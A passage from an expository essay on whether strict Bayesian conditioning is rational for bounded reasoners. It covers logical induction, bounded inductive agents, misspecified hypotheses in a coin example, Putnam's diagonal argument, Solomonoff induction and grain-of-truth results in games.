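Her new credences are 10% in A, 60% in B and 70% in C. She has deleted what she ruled out and rescaled the rest, as the walker did when she learned that it had rained. She didn't need to have credences in the four columns beforehand, as long as some set of weights fits her credences both before and after. Pettigrew shows that a bookmaker can exploit any plan for which no such weights exist.

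This theory should appeal to a strict Bayesian because it treats a proof as one more thing to condition on. But until an agent rules something out, the theory lets her believe almost anything. A student who is 99% sure, for no reason, that a distant digit of pi is a 9 satisfies it as well as one who is 10% sure. An agent who never reasons also satisfies it.

Pettigrew answers the complaint about laziness by taking into account the effort of thinking. A theorem of I. J. Good's implies that an agent never expects to make worse decisions after conditioning on free information. Reasoning takes effort, so an agent ought to do it when she expects the improvement in her later choices to outweigh that effort. An experienced logic teacher is therefore irrational if she doubts a simple law she has derived a hundred times, but a beginner who would find the derivation hard may not be irrational to doubt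 it. To be rational, an agent who could reason without effort would have to know all of logic, though not all the facts.

That standard is sensible, but applying it takes thought, as it does with resource rationality. This account also lets an agent rule out possibilities as she learns, but not restore them. The accountant who finished her sum and then remembered how often her sums are wrong needed to restore totals she had already ruled out. If Pettigrew replied that such a fallible method never ruled them out, he would have to explain what raised her confidence to 99%.

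Skipper and Bjerring think that Hacking's standard also excuses plain incompetence. Someone who is 70% confident of rain and 20% confident of "rain or snow" breaks no rule if she hasn't noticed the connection. Elga and Rayo (2021) argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that we can't fix this by requiring agents to respect obvious entailments and excusing them from the rest. Suppose each line of a 200-line proof obviously follows from the one before. If credence may not fall at any step, it can't be lower at line 200 than at line 1. An agent who respects every obvious entailment therefore also respects every difficult one that can be built from them.

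Skipper and Bjerring respond by redefining competence. They measure an agent's resources by the number of inference steps she can carry out. An agent who is 70% confident of rain and can carry out one step is in a position to become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow", whether or not she has done so, but she is not in a position to reach line 200. To make this work, they admit possibilities in which logic fails completely, so A and B may each be true while "A and B" is false. The usual ratio for conditional probability then no longer works, so they replace it with one based on possibilities in which A is true and B is true, regardless of whether "A and B" is. They also don't require an agent to draw any particular inference, pointing out that if she drew every inference within reach, she would clutter her mind with trivialities.

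Elga and Rayo instead give up the assumption that an agent has a single set of credences. They describe two people looking at a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. According to Elga and Rayo, the other solver has one coherent set of credences for when the word has come to mind and another for when it hasn't, and she should act on whichever set is available to her in her circumstances. Shifting her attention gives her access to other obvious information, and she can choose what to attend to next by its expected value.

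The drawback is that we can't say how confident an agent is without specifying the circumstances. We also have to decide how finely to divide the circumstances, and Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that very fine divisions would turn the theory into a list of what the agent happens to do.

All these repairs permit the student's 10%. None explains why it is better than 99%.

### A market in unproved sentences

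Garrabrant and colleagues treat a credence as a price. Each sentence in some formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 75% in a sentence is a price of 75 cents for its share. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

The reasoner also has access to a deductive process, which produces a growing list of established sentences, much as a community of mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

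The buyers and sellers, called traders, are rules that take the number of the day and produce orders, which may depend on prices up to and including that day's. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning the time a trader needs to work out its strategy may grow no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. Traders can therefore compute for longer as the days pass, but they can't carry out a calculation whose length doubles daily.

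A trader's performance is judged by the value of its cash and shares in every case still open. An open case is a way of assigning true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the sentences published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all open cases, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

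If a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Suppose the proof appears on day 11. By then the trader has spent $5 on ten shares, and the worst outcome not yet ruled out is losing all of it. After the proof, each new share still costs 50 cents but is certain to be worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and the profit keeps growing without limit, so these prices fail the test.

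A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5, and a proof that at least one of the two is true is then added to the database. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every case consistent with the database, even if neither sentence is ever proved on its own.

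In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) objects that a bet on a sentence with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome, so he confines his own theory to questions that a computation can settle. Logical induction gives such bets a value without an outcome by valuing a trader's holdings in every case that is still open. Still, a trader who holds only a share of one unsettleable sentence will never learn whether the bet was a good one.

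The criterion relaxes the Dutch book test in two ways. It covers only traders whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time, and it allows finite losses. A reasoner may lose a billion dollars to a trader and still pass, as long as its total losses stay bounded.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some computable prices pass, by showing how to calculate them. The result isn't obvious, since infinitely many traders see the prices before they trade.

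The calculation begins with a list of all the efficient traders, made by pairing every program with every time limit. One trader from the list joins the market each day, so the reasoner has only finitely many to deal with on any given day.

Next, each trader gets a budget, because otherwise one trader's losses could be large enough to offset another's gains. The budget scales back any order that could put the trader behind by more than a fixed cap in some open case. Nobody knows in advance how much a good trader has to risk, so the list includes copies of each trader with caps of $1, $2, and so on.

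The copies are then merged into one large trader, which gives less weight to later traders and larger caps. The copy of trader k with a cap of b dollars has weight 1/2^(k+b). The first trader's weighted copies can lose at most a quarter of $1, an eighth of $2, a sixteenth of $3 and so on, which adds up to $1. The second trader's can lose at most 50 cents in total, the third's 25 cents, and so on, so the merged trader can lose at most $2.

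Finally, the reasoner looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing that day. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the merged trader would buy three shares at 40 cents, buy one at 60 cents, and sell one at 80 cents. At some price between 60 and 80 cents, it will neither buy nor sell. If it would still buy at $1, the reasoner sets the price at $1, because no share is ever worth more. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all of them at once. The reasoner then searches through lists of fractions for prices close enough to these to limit the merged trader's gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds $1.

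The search succeeds only because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. Take the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents it is true and its shares are worth buying, but at 50 cents it is false and they are worthless. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, whereas one whose orders change smoothly must pass through a price at which it doesn't trade.

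These steps yield a short proof. Suppose the third trader on the list could exploit the market while keeping its possible losses under $8. Its copy with an $8 cap would then never have an order scaled back, and would gain without limit. That copy has a weight of 1/2^11, or 1/2,048, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the merged trader would also gain without limit. But the reasoner has chosen prices that limit the merged trader's gain to $1. The copy's weighted gain can therefore be at most $3, which is that $1 plus the $2 the other copies could lose. So the third trader can gain no more than 2,048 × $3, or $6,144, however long it trades.

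### What such prices learn

To apply the criterion to the student's 10%, consider a series of sentences, each stating that a certain digit of pi is a 7. The digits must be far enough out that no trader can compute them in time, though a long enough calculation would settle each sentence in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth value in this series is already too long to write out. They assume that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

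If the reasoner kept pricing such sentences at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share of each. On 1,000 sentences it would take in $150 and pay out about $100. It could limit its possible loss on unsettled sales to $17 by never having more than 20 of them at once. If the reasoner kept pricing the sentences at 6 cents, another trader could buy one share of each of 1,000 sentences for $60 and get back about $100. Either trader could keep profiting forever, so a logical inductor can't keep making either mistake, and its prices for new sentences in the series tend to 10 cents. Each price goes to $0 or $1 once the sentence is proved or disproved.

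Prices can also approach the right value before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input, one can prove it by running the program, which may take years. A trader who buys shares in "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever the price is below 95 cents will eventually make at least 5 cents on each. The price for input n on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the run would finish long after that day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the way G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its axioms neither prove nor refute, so it never becomes certain of the general claim that the program always outputs 0, 1 or 2.

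Prices also converge, as Demski thought credences should. If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are coherent. In the long run, a logical inductor also predicts its own current prices accurately and treats its later prices as reliable.

None of this requires the reasoner to condition. A conjecture's price can change on a day when nothing relevant has been added to the database, because a new trader has joined or an existing one has finished a longer analysis. Demski had complained that Jeffrey described how a credence may change but not what makes it change. In logical induction, the traders' bets change it. The reasoner can still condition on observations. If it accepts a new axiom and uses its old prices conditional on that axiom, the result is a logical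 inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Bayes' rule is therefore still one good way to respond to a new fact, but the theory doesn't require every rational change in belief to follow it.

### An agent with a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is impractical partly because its search for prices is so large. With only 30 sentences, and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^60 lists of prices to consider. The algorithm also can't prioritize, so an engineer who needs to know by Friday whether a particular program will halt can't make it work on that program first.

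On any given day the prices may be badly incoherent. The algorithm prices only finitely many sentences each day and leaves the rest at zero, so a long enough sentence and its negation are both priced at zero. Anyone who bought both would be certain to gain a dollar. The algorithm corrects such prices as it reaches more sentences, but there are always others it hasn't reached.

A deeper limitation is that the criterion puts no condition on any particular day. If someone replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from a finite number of bad days. There is also no general bound on how many days the reasoner needs to learn a pattern. The proof above allowed the third trader to gain up to $6,144, and the same reasoning allows the hundredth trader to gain about $8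 × 10^30, even with a cap of only $1. If the hundredth trader is the first to detect a useful pattern, prices could fail to reflect that pattern for a very long time.

In the pi example, the trader who sells at 15 cents makes proven profits only as the deductive process settles the digits, and no computer that could exist would be able to compute even the fourth. Nobody will therefore ever observe the theorem's effect on those sentences, even though the theorem is true.

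Even the long-run guarantee of calibration has exceptions. Suppose that questions arrive in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that every answer in a batch depends on whether the same unpredictable digit is even. The right credence for each new batch is 50%. But after a batch of a million true answers, nearly all of the reasoner's 50% predictions will have come true, and after the next batch nearly all may have turned out false. Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee only that the proportion that came true returns to the correct figure infinitely often.

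MacFie proposes a more practical standard than a theory of this sort provides for an agent with limited time. We fix the time available and look for the method that scores best within it, averaged over the questions likely to come up. This standard compares methods that people could use, so it suits an examiner or an engineer better. But someone has to supply the distribution of questions, and different distributions may favour different methods. MacFie also shows why no theory can do much with a single question. The best answer is the truth, so a method that happens to have that answer written into it will beat any method that has to calculate it.

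So a theory has to judge a way of reasoning over many questions, and people disagree about how many. The limit theorems rule out a reasoner who keeps making the same detectable mistake, and show that a computable reasoner can eventually avoid every such mistake. They also explain why the student's 10% is better than 99%, since a very simple trader could exploit a habit of being nearly sure of unpredictable digits but not a habit of saying 10%. The theorems don't establish that 10% is right for this digit today, and a friend who answers 30% on the first ten occasions hasn't violated them.

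### Decisions without logical omniscience

An agent needs more than prices to decide what to do. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of long series of decisions, the agent picks an option each time and estimates its reward. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule that outputs a recommended option and the reward to expect from it, and the list might contain every rule that a computer can apply within a given time.

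"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" defines a boundedly rational inductive agent as one that meets two requirements. First, the agent's estimates of its rewards must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by following its advice and the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

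Their first example uses binary digits of pi. In each round the agent can take a stated sum or the value in dollars of a distant binary digit, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory advises it to calculate the digit, which may be out of the question. Suppose that the sum alternates between 30 and 60 cents and that the agent can't predict the digits better than chance:

| Policy | When the sum is 30 cents | When the sum is 60 cents | Average reward |
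|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sum | 30 cents | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| Always take the digit | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Take whichever is worth more on average | 50 cents | 60 cents | 55 cents |

One hypothesis recommends the sum and promises exactly that amount. Because the promise is always met, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and must eventually estimate at least 60 cents whenever the sum is 60. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 49 cents. The digit pays about 50 cents on average in repeated tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, or one that promises 49.9 cents. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to an average of about 55 cents. Because it may not overestimate, it must also earn about that much on average, which requires taking the digit when the sum is 30 cents and the sum when it is 60, in all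 but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

In the second example, the agent can take either 50 cents or a sealed box. Someone has already run the agent's program on this choice, and put $1 in the box if the program takes the 50 cents or left the box empty if it takes the box. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will do. If it knows that it will take the 50 cents, it knows that the box contains $1, so it should take the box. If it knows that it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty, so it should take the 50 cents. No agent, however fast it computes, can both know its choice in advance and choose the better option here.

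A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty because it judges an option by the rewards it has received from choosing it. Following the hypothesis "take the 50 cents and expect 50 cents" always yields the predicted reward, so the agent's estimates must eventually reach at least 50 cents. Since the box is empty every time the agent opens it, the agent can earn what it estimates only by taking the 50 cents almost every time.

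The agent can't stop testing, since some hypothesis will always predict $1 from the box, but the tests can become rare. If the agent opens the box only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, by round 1,024 it will have opened it 11 times and earned an average of 49.5 cents per round. Each test adds a dollar to the gap between the total reward that hypothesis predicted and the total the agent received, so the agent always has grounds for rejecting it.

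The theory shares the main weakness of logical induction, because an agent can satisfy it while behaving foolishly for any finite number of rounds. It also counts only the immediate reward from each decision, not the decision's effect on later ones. And it may not determine how two such agents will play a game against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, two agents that satisfy the theory may learn either to cooperate or to betray each other every time.

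## Whether more computing power can rescue strict updating

A faster computer would remove some of the difficulties described so far. The student could calculate her digit of pi, and the host could search her guest lists. A faster computer would not help the agent in the sealed-box example from Oesterheld and colleagues, because the box's contents depend on the agent's own choice.

Defenders of strict updating can hope that every failure that matters comes from limited resources, in which case Bayes' rule would be correct for an agent with enough computing power. The critics' best evidence against this comes from a case that needs almost no calculation.

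### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a referee believes that his coin came from a joke shop that sells two kinds, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time. He gives each kind a credence of 50%, but the coin is in fact fair. Demski uses this case in both *Radical Probabilism* and *Reflective Bayesianism*.

A head is twice as likely from a heads-heavy coin as from a tails-heavy one, so each head doubles the odds in favour of "heads-heavy" and each tail halves them. The referee's odds are therefore:

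2^(heads − tails)

| Heads minus tails | Credence in "heads-heavy" | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails follows a random walk. It reaches ever larger values, but with probability 1 it also keeps returning to zero, so the referee's credence never settles. After 10,000 tosses there is about a one-in-three chance that heads or tails is ahead by 100 or more, which would give him odds of over 10^30 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Yet his credence will eventually return to 50%, and the next toss will then move it 17 points up or down.

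His forecasts suffer too. A common penalty for a forecast is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, measured in bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of one bit whatever happens. When the referee is nearly certain that the coin is heads-heavy, he forecasts heads at two thirds. His penalty is then 0.585 bits for a head and 1.585 bits for a tail, for an average of 1.085. A friend who always says 50% averages 0.085 bits less per toss. Over 10,000 tosses, the referee's total penalty is typically about 800 bits higher than his friend's, after allowing for the times when his two hypotheses are evenly matched.

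Consider an agent who watches flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, both of which say the coin is biased. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, and the calculations are simple, so a faster machine would only give him the same credences sooner. Demski points out that he would do better to settle on equal credences in the two hypotheses, though Bayes' rule doesn't keep him there. He would do better still to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

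### What the referee can say for himself

The referee can reply that he gave this world a probability of zero, so he has no reason to worry about how his method performs in it. If the coin is heads-heavy, heads will pull ahead by about one every three tosses and his credence that it is heads-heavy will approach 100%. If it is tails-heavy, the reverse will happen. His own prior therefore implies that his beliefs will converge with probability 1.

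A general theorem supports him. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers an agent who gives positive weight to each hypothesis on a list, which may be infinite. If one of them is the true process, then with probability 1 the agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities. The requirement that the list include the true process is called realizability, and the referee's list doesn't meet it.

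In Demski's imagined conversation, Jeffrey asks whether the dogmatic probabilist is happy with a method that performs terribly in the real world. Nobody can write down a hypothesis that describes the whole world in enough detail to predict it, so nobody's set of hypotheses includes the true process. Physicists have excellent theories, but using them to predict everything a person will see tomorrow would take far more computation than the person has.

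The defender can retreat to a weaker kind of realizability, which requires only that one hypothesis on the list predicts better than the others. Sterkenburg gives a bound that suits this retreat. Suppose a hypothesis starts with weight w. The agent's probability for any sequence of results is a weighted sum over the whole list, so it is at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives the sequence. Taking logarithms gives:

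agent's total penalty ≤ hypothesis's total penalty + log₂(1/w)

This holds for every sequence, whether or not the agent thought it possible. The referee gave each hypothesis a weight of one half, so he is never more than one bit worse than whichever has done better. He loses 800 bits to his friend only because both of his hypotheses lose about that many too. If he had given "fair" a weight of 1% at the start, he would never have fallen more than 6.6 bits behind the friend.

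The list can also include forecasters who ignore Bayes' rule. If the referee knows someone who forecasts by intuition, he can add her forecasts to the list as one more hypothesis. He is then almost guaranteed to match her to within a few bits, though he needs enough computing time to run every forecaster on the list. More computing power does help here, because it lets him use a longer list.

So the coin case is weak evidence that conditioning is a bad way to use a given list of hypotheses. But it does show that an agent can use a poor list perfectly and never find out, since the referee can apply Bayes' rule without learning that both of his hypotheses predict badly. He could notice by checking his calibration, because for long stretches he gives heads a probability of about two thirds, and heads comes up about half the time.

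### Betting against someone who never settles

Demski thinks that never settling down is itself irrational, and he uses a bet to show why. Suppose a ticket is worth $1 if the coin is heads-heavy. A bookmaker buys the ticket from the referee for 33 cents when the referee's credence in "heads-heavy" is one third, then sells it back for 67 cents when that credence climbs to two thirds. With a fair coin, the bookmaker can repeat this forever and make about 33 cents each time.

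But if the coin is tails-heavy, the ticket's price may sink towards zero and never recover, and the bookmaker will lose his 33 cents. By the referee's credences, a price of 33 cents has a 50% chance of ever reaching 67. The referee therefore thinks the bookmaker is equally likely to gain or lose 33 cents, and considers the arrangement fair.

The bookmaker is sure of a profit only if he knows that the price will come back up, and the referee doesn't know that. Demski found the same flaw in Lewis's argument, where the bookmaker had to know how the walker would update. If the flaw undermines the case for Bayes' rule, it also undermines this simple version of the case for convergence.

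Logical induction avoids the problem because its traders are allowed to risk a limited loss, and the bookmaker never risks more than the price of one ticket. A logical inductor's beliefs must therefore converge even in worlds that a Bayesian's prior would rule out. Demski mentions that other versions of radical probabilism have different convergence proofs.

Convergence is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee good forecasts. If the referee permanently fixed his credence in "heads-heavy" at 90%, it would count as having converged, but he would still lose about 0.053 bits a toss to his friend forever.

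### The sequence that defeats any program

A defender of strict updating can keep adding hypotheses. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, it gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. If the coin is fair, this probability approaches 1/2 as the number of tosses grows.

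Demski's Jeffrey then proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. At the ends of the first five runs, Laplace's rule forecasts heads at 86%, 19%, 83%, 17% and 83%, and its forecasts keep swinging after that. The defender can add the hypothesis that each toss tends to repeat the one before. Jeffrey can then answer with another sequence, and Demski isn't sure who would eventually win. He mentions a theorem that no computable prior can guarantee convergence when the agent can observe logical combinations of facts, but warns that it has many caveats.

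For prediction, though, Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to construct a sequence that defeats any given agent whose forecasts a computer can calculate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes the method. At each step, one runs the agent's forecasting program on the results so far and makes the next result whichever of heads or tails the program gave the lower probability, or tails if the probabilities are equal.

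Against Laplace's rule, the recipe goes like this:

| Toss | Forecast for heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | Heads |
| 3 | 2/4 | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Heads |

The results alternate between tails and heads forever. A child would spot the pattern, but Laplace's rule never predicts it, because the rule's predictions don't depend on the order of the results.

A cleverer program would produce a more complicated sequence, but the same argument applies. The program never assigns more than 50% probability to the actual outcome, so it loses at least one bit on every toss. Yet the sequence is computable, because a second program with a copy of the first could work it out and predict every toss perfectly.

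Making the forecaster bigger doesn't help much. According to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, for any forecaster, however sophisticated, a program longer by only a fixed amount can generate a sequence that the forecaster fails to predict.

For every computable prior, a computer can generate a sequence of tosses on which a strict Bayesian loses at least one bit per toss forever. If the sequence were on the agent's list of hypotheses with weight w, the agent's total loss on it would be at most log₂(1/w) bits. The sequence therefore can't be on the list, and the prior gives it zero probability. So no computable agent can guarantee realizability by listing every computable world.

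The argument doesn't show that another method would do better. It doesn't use Bayes' rule, so it applies equally to Laplace, to someone's trained judgement if a computer could imitate it, and to logical induction. If a coin lands heads exactly when a logical inductor's price for "heads" is below 50 cents, the price ends up near 50 cents and the inductor loses about one bit per toss, like the other methods. Its guarantee still holds, because the guarantee is only that no efficient trader can exploit it, and a trader that can't work out the price in advance has no way to profit. The strict Bayesian's convergence theorem, by contrast, requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, which isn't always possible for a computable agent.

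### A prior that no computer can use

The argument leaves room for an uncomputable agent. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every computable pattern among its hypotheses. The prior probability of a sequence is roughly the chance that a computer's output begins with that sequence when the computer is given random coin flips as its program. A 100-bit program has a 1 in 2^100 chance of coming up, so an agent with this prior loses at most about 100 bits in total relative to that program's predictions, however long the sequence is.

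Demski thinks it makes more sense to treat Solomonoff induction as a search for the best computable way to predict than as a claim that the universe is computable, because any forecaster we build will be computable even if the universe isn't. On that reading, Solomonoff's agent predicts any sequence almost as well as any forecaster we could build.

This agent is also impossible to build, because its forecasts are only limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually get as close as you like to the right number, but it can't compute how close any given guess is, and a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

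An agent could calculate Solomonoff's forecasts if it had a more powerful machine, one that could tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. But the world might then contain a machine of the same kind, running Putnam's recipe against the agent. Sterkenburg notes that the proof can be repeated at every level of the standard hierarchy of ever more powerful imaginary machines. Each increase in power lengthens the list but still leaves some sequence outside it.

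Solomonoff hoped that his prior could still serve as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Neth finds a tension between two replies that defenders of this idea usually give. One objection is that the prior depends on the choice of programming language. In a strange enough language, a row of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a row of zeros. Defenders reply that agents who start with different languages will almost certainly come to agree as the data accumulate. Another objection is that no one can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can approximate it.

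Neth shows that the two answers conflict. Any usable approximation is computable, so by Putnam's argument it rules out some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they are no longer guaranteed to agree. One of them may even have to assign some probability to the two ending in maximal disagreement after updating on the same evidence.

Sterkenburg's objection goes further, because for any forecasting program, we can choose a language and a time limit that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no program, just as Vovk's hidden evidence could explain almost any record of forecasts. Each approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its ability to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg concludes that people would do better to think hard about what their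 actual method assumes. For the referee, that would have meant asking why he trusted the joke shop.

### Conditioning that no program can carry out

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that an agent with a computable prior may be unable to condition on what it sees, however long it computes. Cooper's NP-hardness result is only about time, so an agent with enough time could still update.

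One of their constructions relies on the difference between fractions and other numbers. Suppose a machine tosses a hidden coin. On heads it picks a fraction between 0 and 1 at random. On tails it picks a point between 0 and 1 at random, which is almost certain not to be a fraction. It then prints the number's decimal digits without end. Given the exact number, the probability of heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 if it isn't. But every finite string of digits could be the start of either, so a program that reads the digits can never output this probability.

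The central example is a pair of random numbers that a program can generate together to any accuracy. A program that could calculate the distribution of one number given the other could also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. So there is no general procedure for conditioning, not even an extremely slow one.

This result rules out a program that conditions correctly in every model anyone could write down, but it doesn't affect most of statistics. An agent that has seen ten digits can condition on them by ordinary arithmetic. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning becomes computable when independent noise blurs the measurement, provided the noise's distribution is smooth enough and a program can calculate it. Most real instruments at least roughly meet these conditions.

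### Agents that predict each other

Putnam's recipe for defeating a predictor fits opponents better than it fits coins. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can work out what you expect will play something else. If two players each had a perfect model of the other, each model would have to contain a model of its owner, which would contain a model of the other player, and so on. The two players can't both be simpler than the world they are trying to predict.

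The defender in Demski's conversation answers that rational players would come to treat each other's moves as random, with each move having a probability of one third. Whether strict Bayesians can reach that view depends on which hypotheses they start with.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about games that the same players repeat forever. If each player updates by Bayes' rule, plays the best response to his beliefs, and starts with a positive probability for the strategies the others are actually using, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The condition on the starting probabilities, known as a grain of truth, is realizability applied to other agents.

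Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain why the condition is hard to meet. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if each player's list contains only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player betrays me, then betray forever", the best response to any mixture of them has the same form and so is already on the list. If the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response to the longer list is no longer on it. This is typical, because an agent that finds the best response to everything on its list usually has to be more powerful than anything on the list, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

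Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can ask it whether a given program will print 1 with a probability above, say, 50%, and the program may consult the same oracle. Someone could write a program that asks the oracle about its own output, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly 50%. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

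With this device, they construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian agents that consider the whole class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent can have a grain of truth even when its world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. A Bayesian who always takes the action that looks best may never learn such a game, because he will never try a move that his prior wrongly implies would ruin him for good. The paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts as if it were true. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and colleagues (2025) think that this work did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which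 was about ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives a proof for that case too.

These results show that strict Bayesians can hold consistent beliefs about one another without any of them being the most powerful. But they all need to consult the same oracle, which is only limit-computable. A real machine could run an approximation to it for a week without being able to determine whether the answer was about to change.

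### Updating more cautiously

An agent that can't be sure the truth is on its list might respond less strongly to evidence. One way is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1 before multiplying, which statisticians call tempering. A fixed power doesn't solve the referee's problem. With a power of one half, his odds would be 2^((heads − tails)/2), which would swing less widely but never settle.

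His credence can settle if the power shrinks as the number of tosses grows. Suppose that after n tosses he divides the difference between heads and tails by n^(3/4), which is 1,000 when n is 10,000. If the coin is fair and heads is ahead by 100, his odds are 2^0.1 to 1 and his credence in "heads-heavy" is about 52%. In the long run it goes to 50%, and he forecasts as well as his friend. But if his list was right all along and the coin really is heads-heavy, this caution makes him learn much more slowly. Heads will be ahead by about 3,333 after 10,000 tosses, which gives him odds of about 10 to 1. Under Bayes' rule he would typically have reached those odds after ten tosses.

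The referee could also give up having a single probability. An agent with imprecise credences keeps a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. His set might contain every process that gives heads a chance between one third and two thirds on each toss, including a fair coin. He might then pay at most 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, and sell one for no less than 67 cents. A fair coin won't ruin him at those prices, but he will turn down a 45-cent ticket that is worth 50 cents on average.

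It is less clear how such an agent should learn. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grove and Halpern, 1998) starts from an argument by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who required an update to make the evidence certain and not to depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. Conditioning is the only rule that meets both requirements for a single distribution, but Grove and Halpern list seven rules that meet them for sets of distributions, some of them absurd. To single out the rule that conditions each distribution in the set on the evidence, they have to add five more requirements, which they admit are less compelling.

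One of the seven rules keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability, so its result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives and on whether it arrives all at once. Suppose the referee starts with his two joke-shop hypotheses and no weights. After a head, this rule keeps "heads-heavy" and discards the other, and a tail on the next toss can't bring it back. If the tail had come first, he would have ended up with "tails-heavy". If he had learned of both tosses at once, he would have kept both hypotheses. So a strict Bayesian who moves to sets of distributions for safety also loses one of the neatest arguments for conditioning.

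A machine can also be made cautious while keeping a single prior and applying Bayes' rule exactly. Its designer might block any action that is dangerous according to at least one hypothesis with a weight of 0.1% or more. This gives protection if the true hypothesis is on the machine's list. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1%. Its weight can fall to 0.1% only if the average probability of the data across the list, weighted by the starting weights, reaches ten times the probability under the true hypothesis. That ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds, who has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. So there is at least a 90% chance that the true hypothesis always keeps enough weight to block actions.

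But the protection depends on realizability. With the referee's original list, seeing ten more heads than tails lowers the probability of "tails-heavy" to just below 0.1%. Only "heads-heavy" then has a veto, so the referee is no more cautious than before.

### What would settle the dispute

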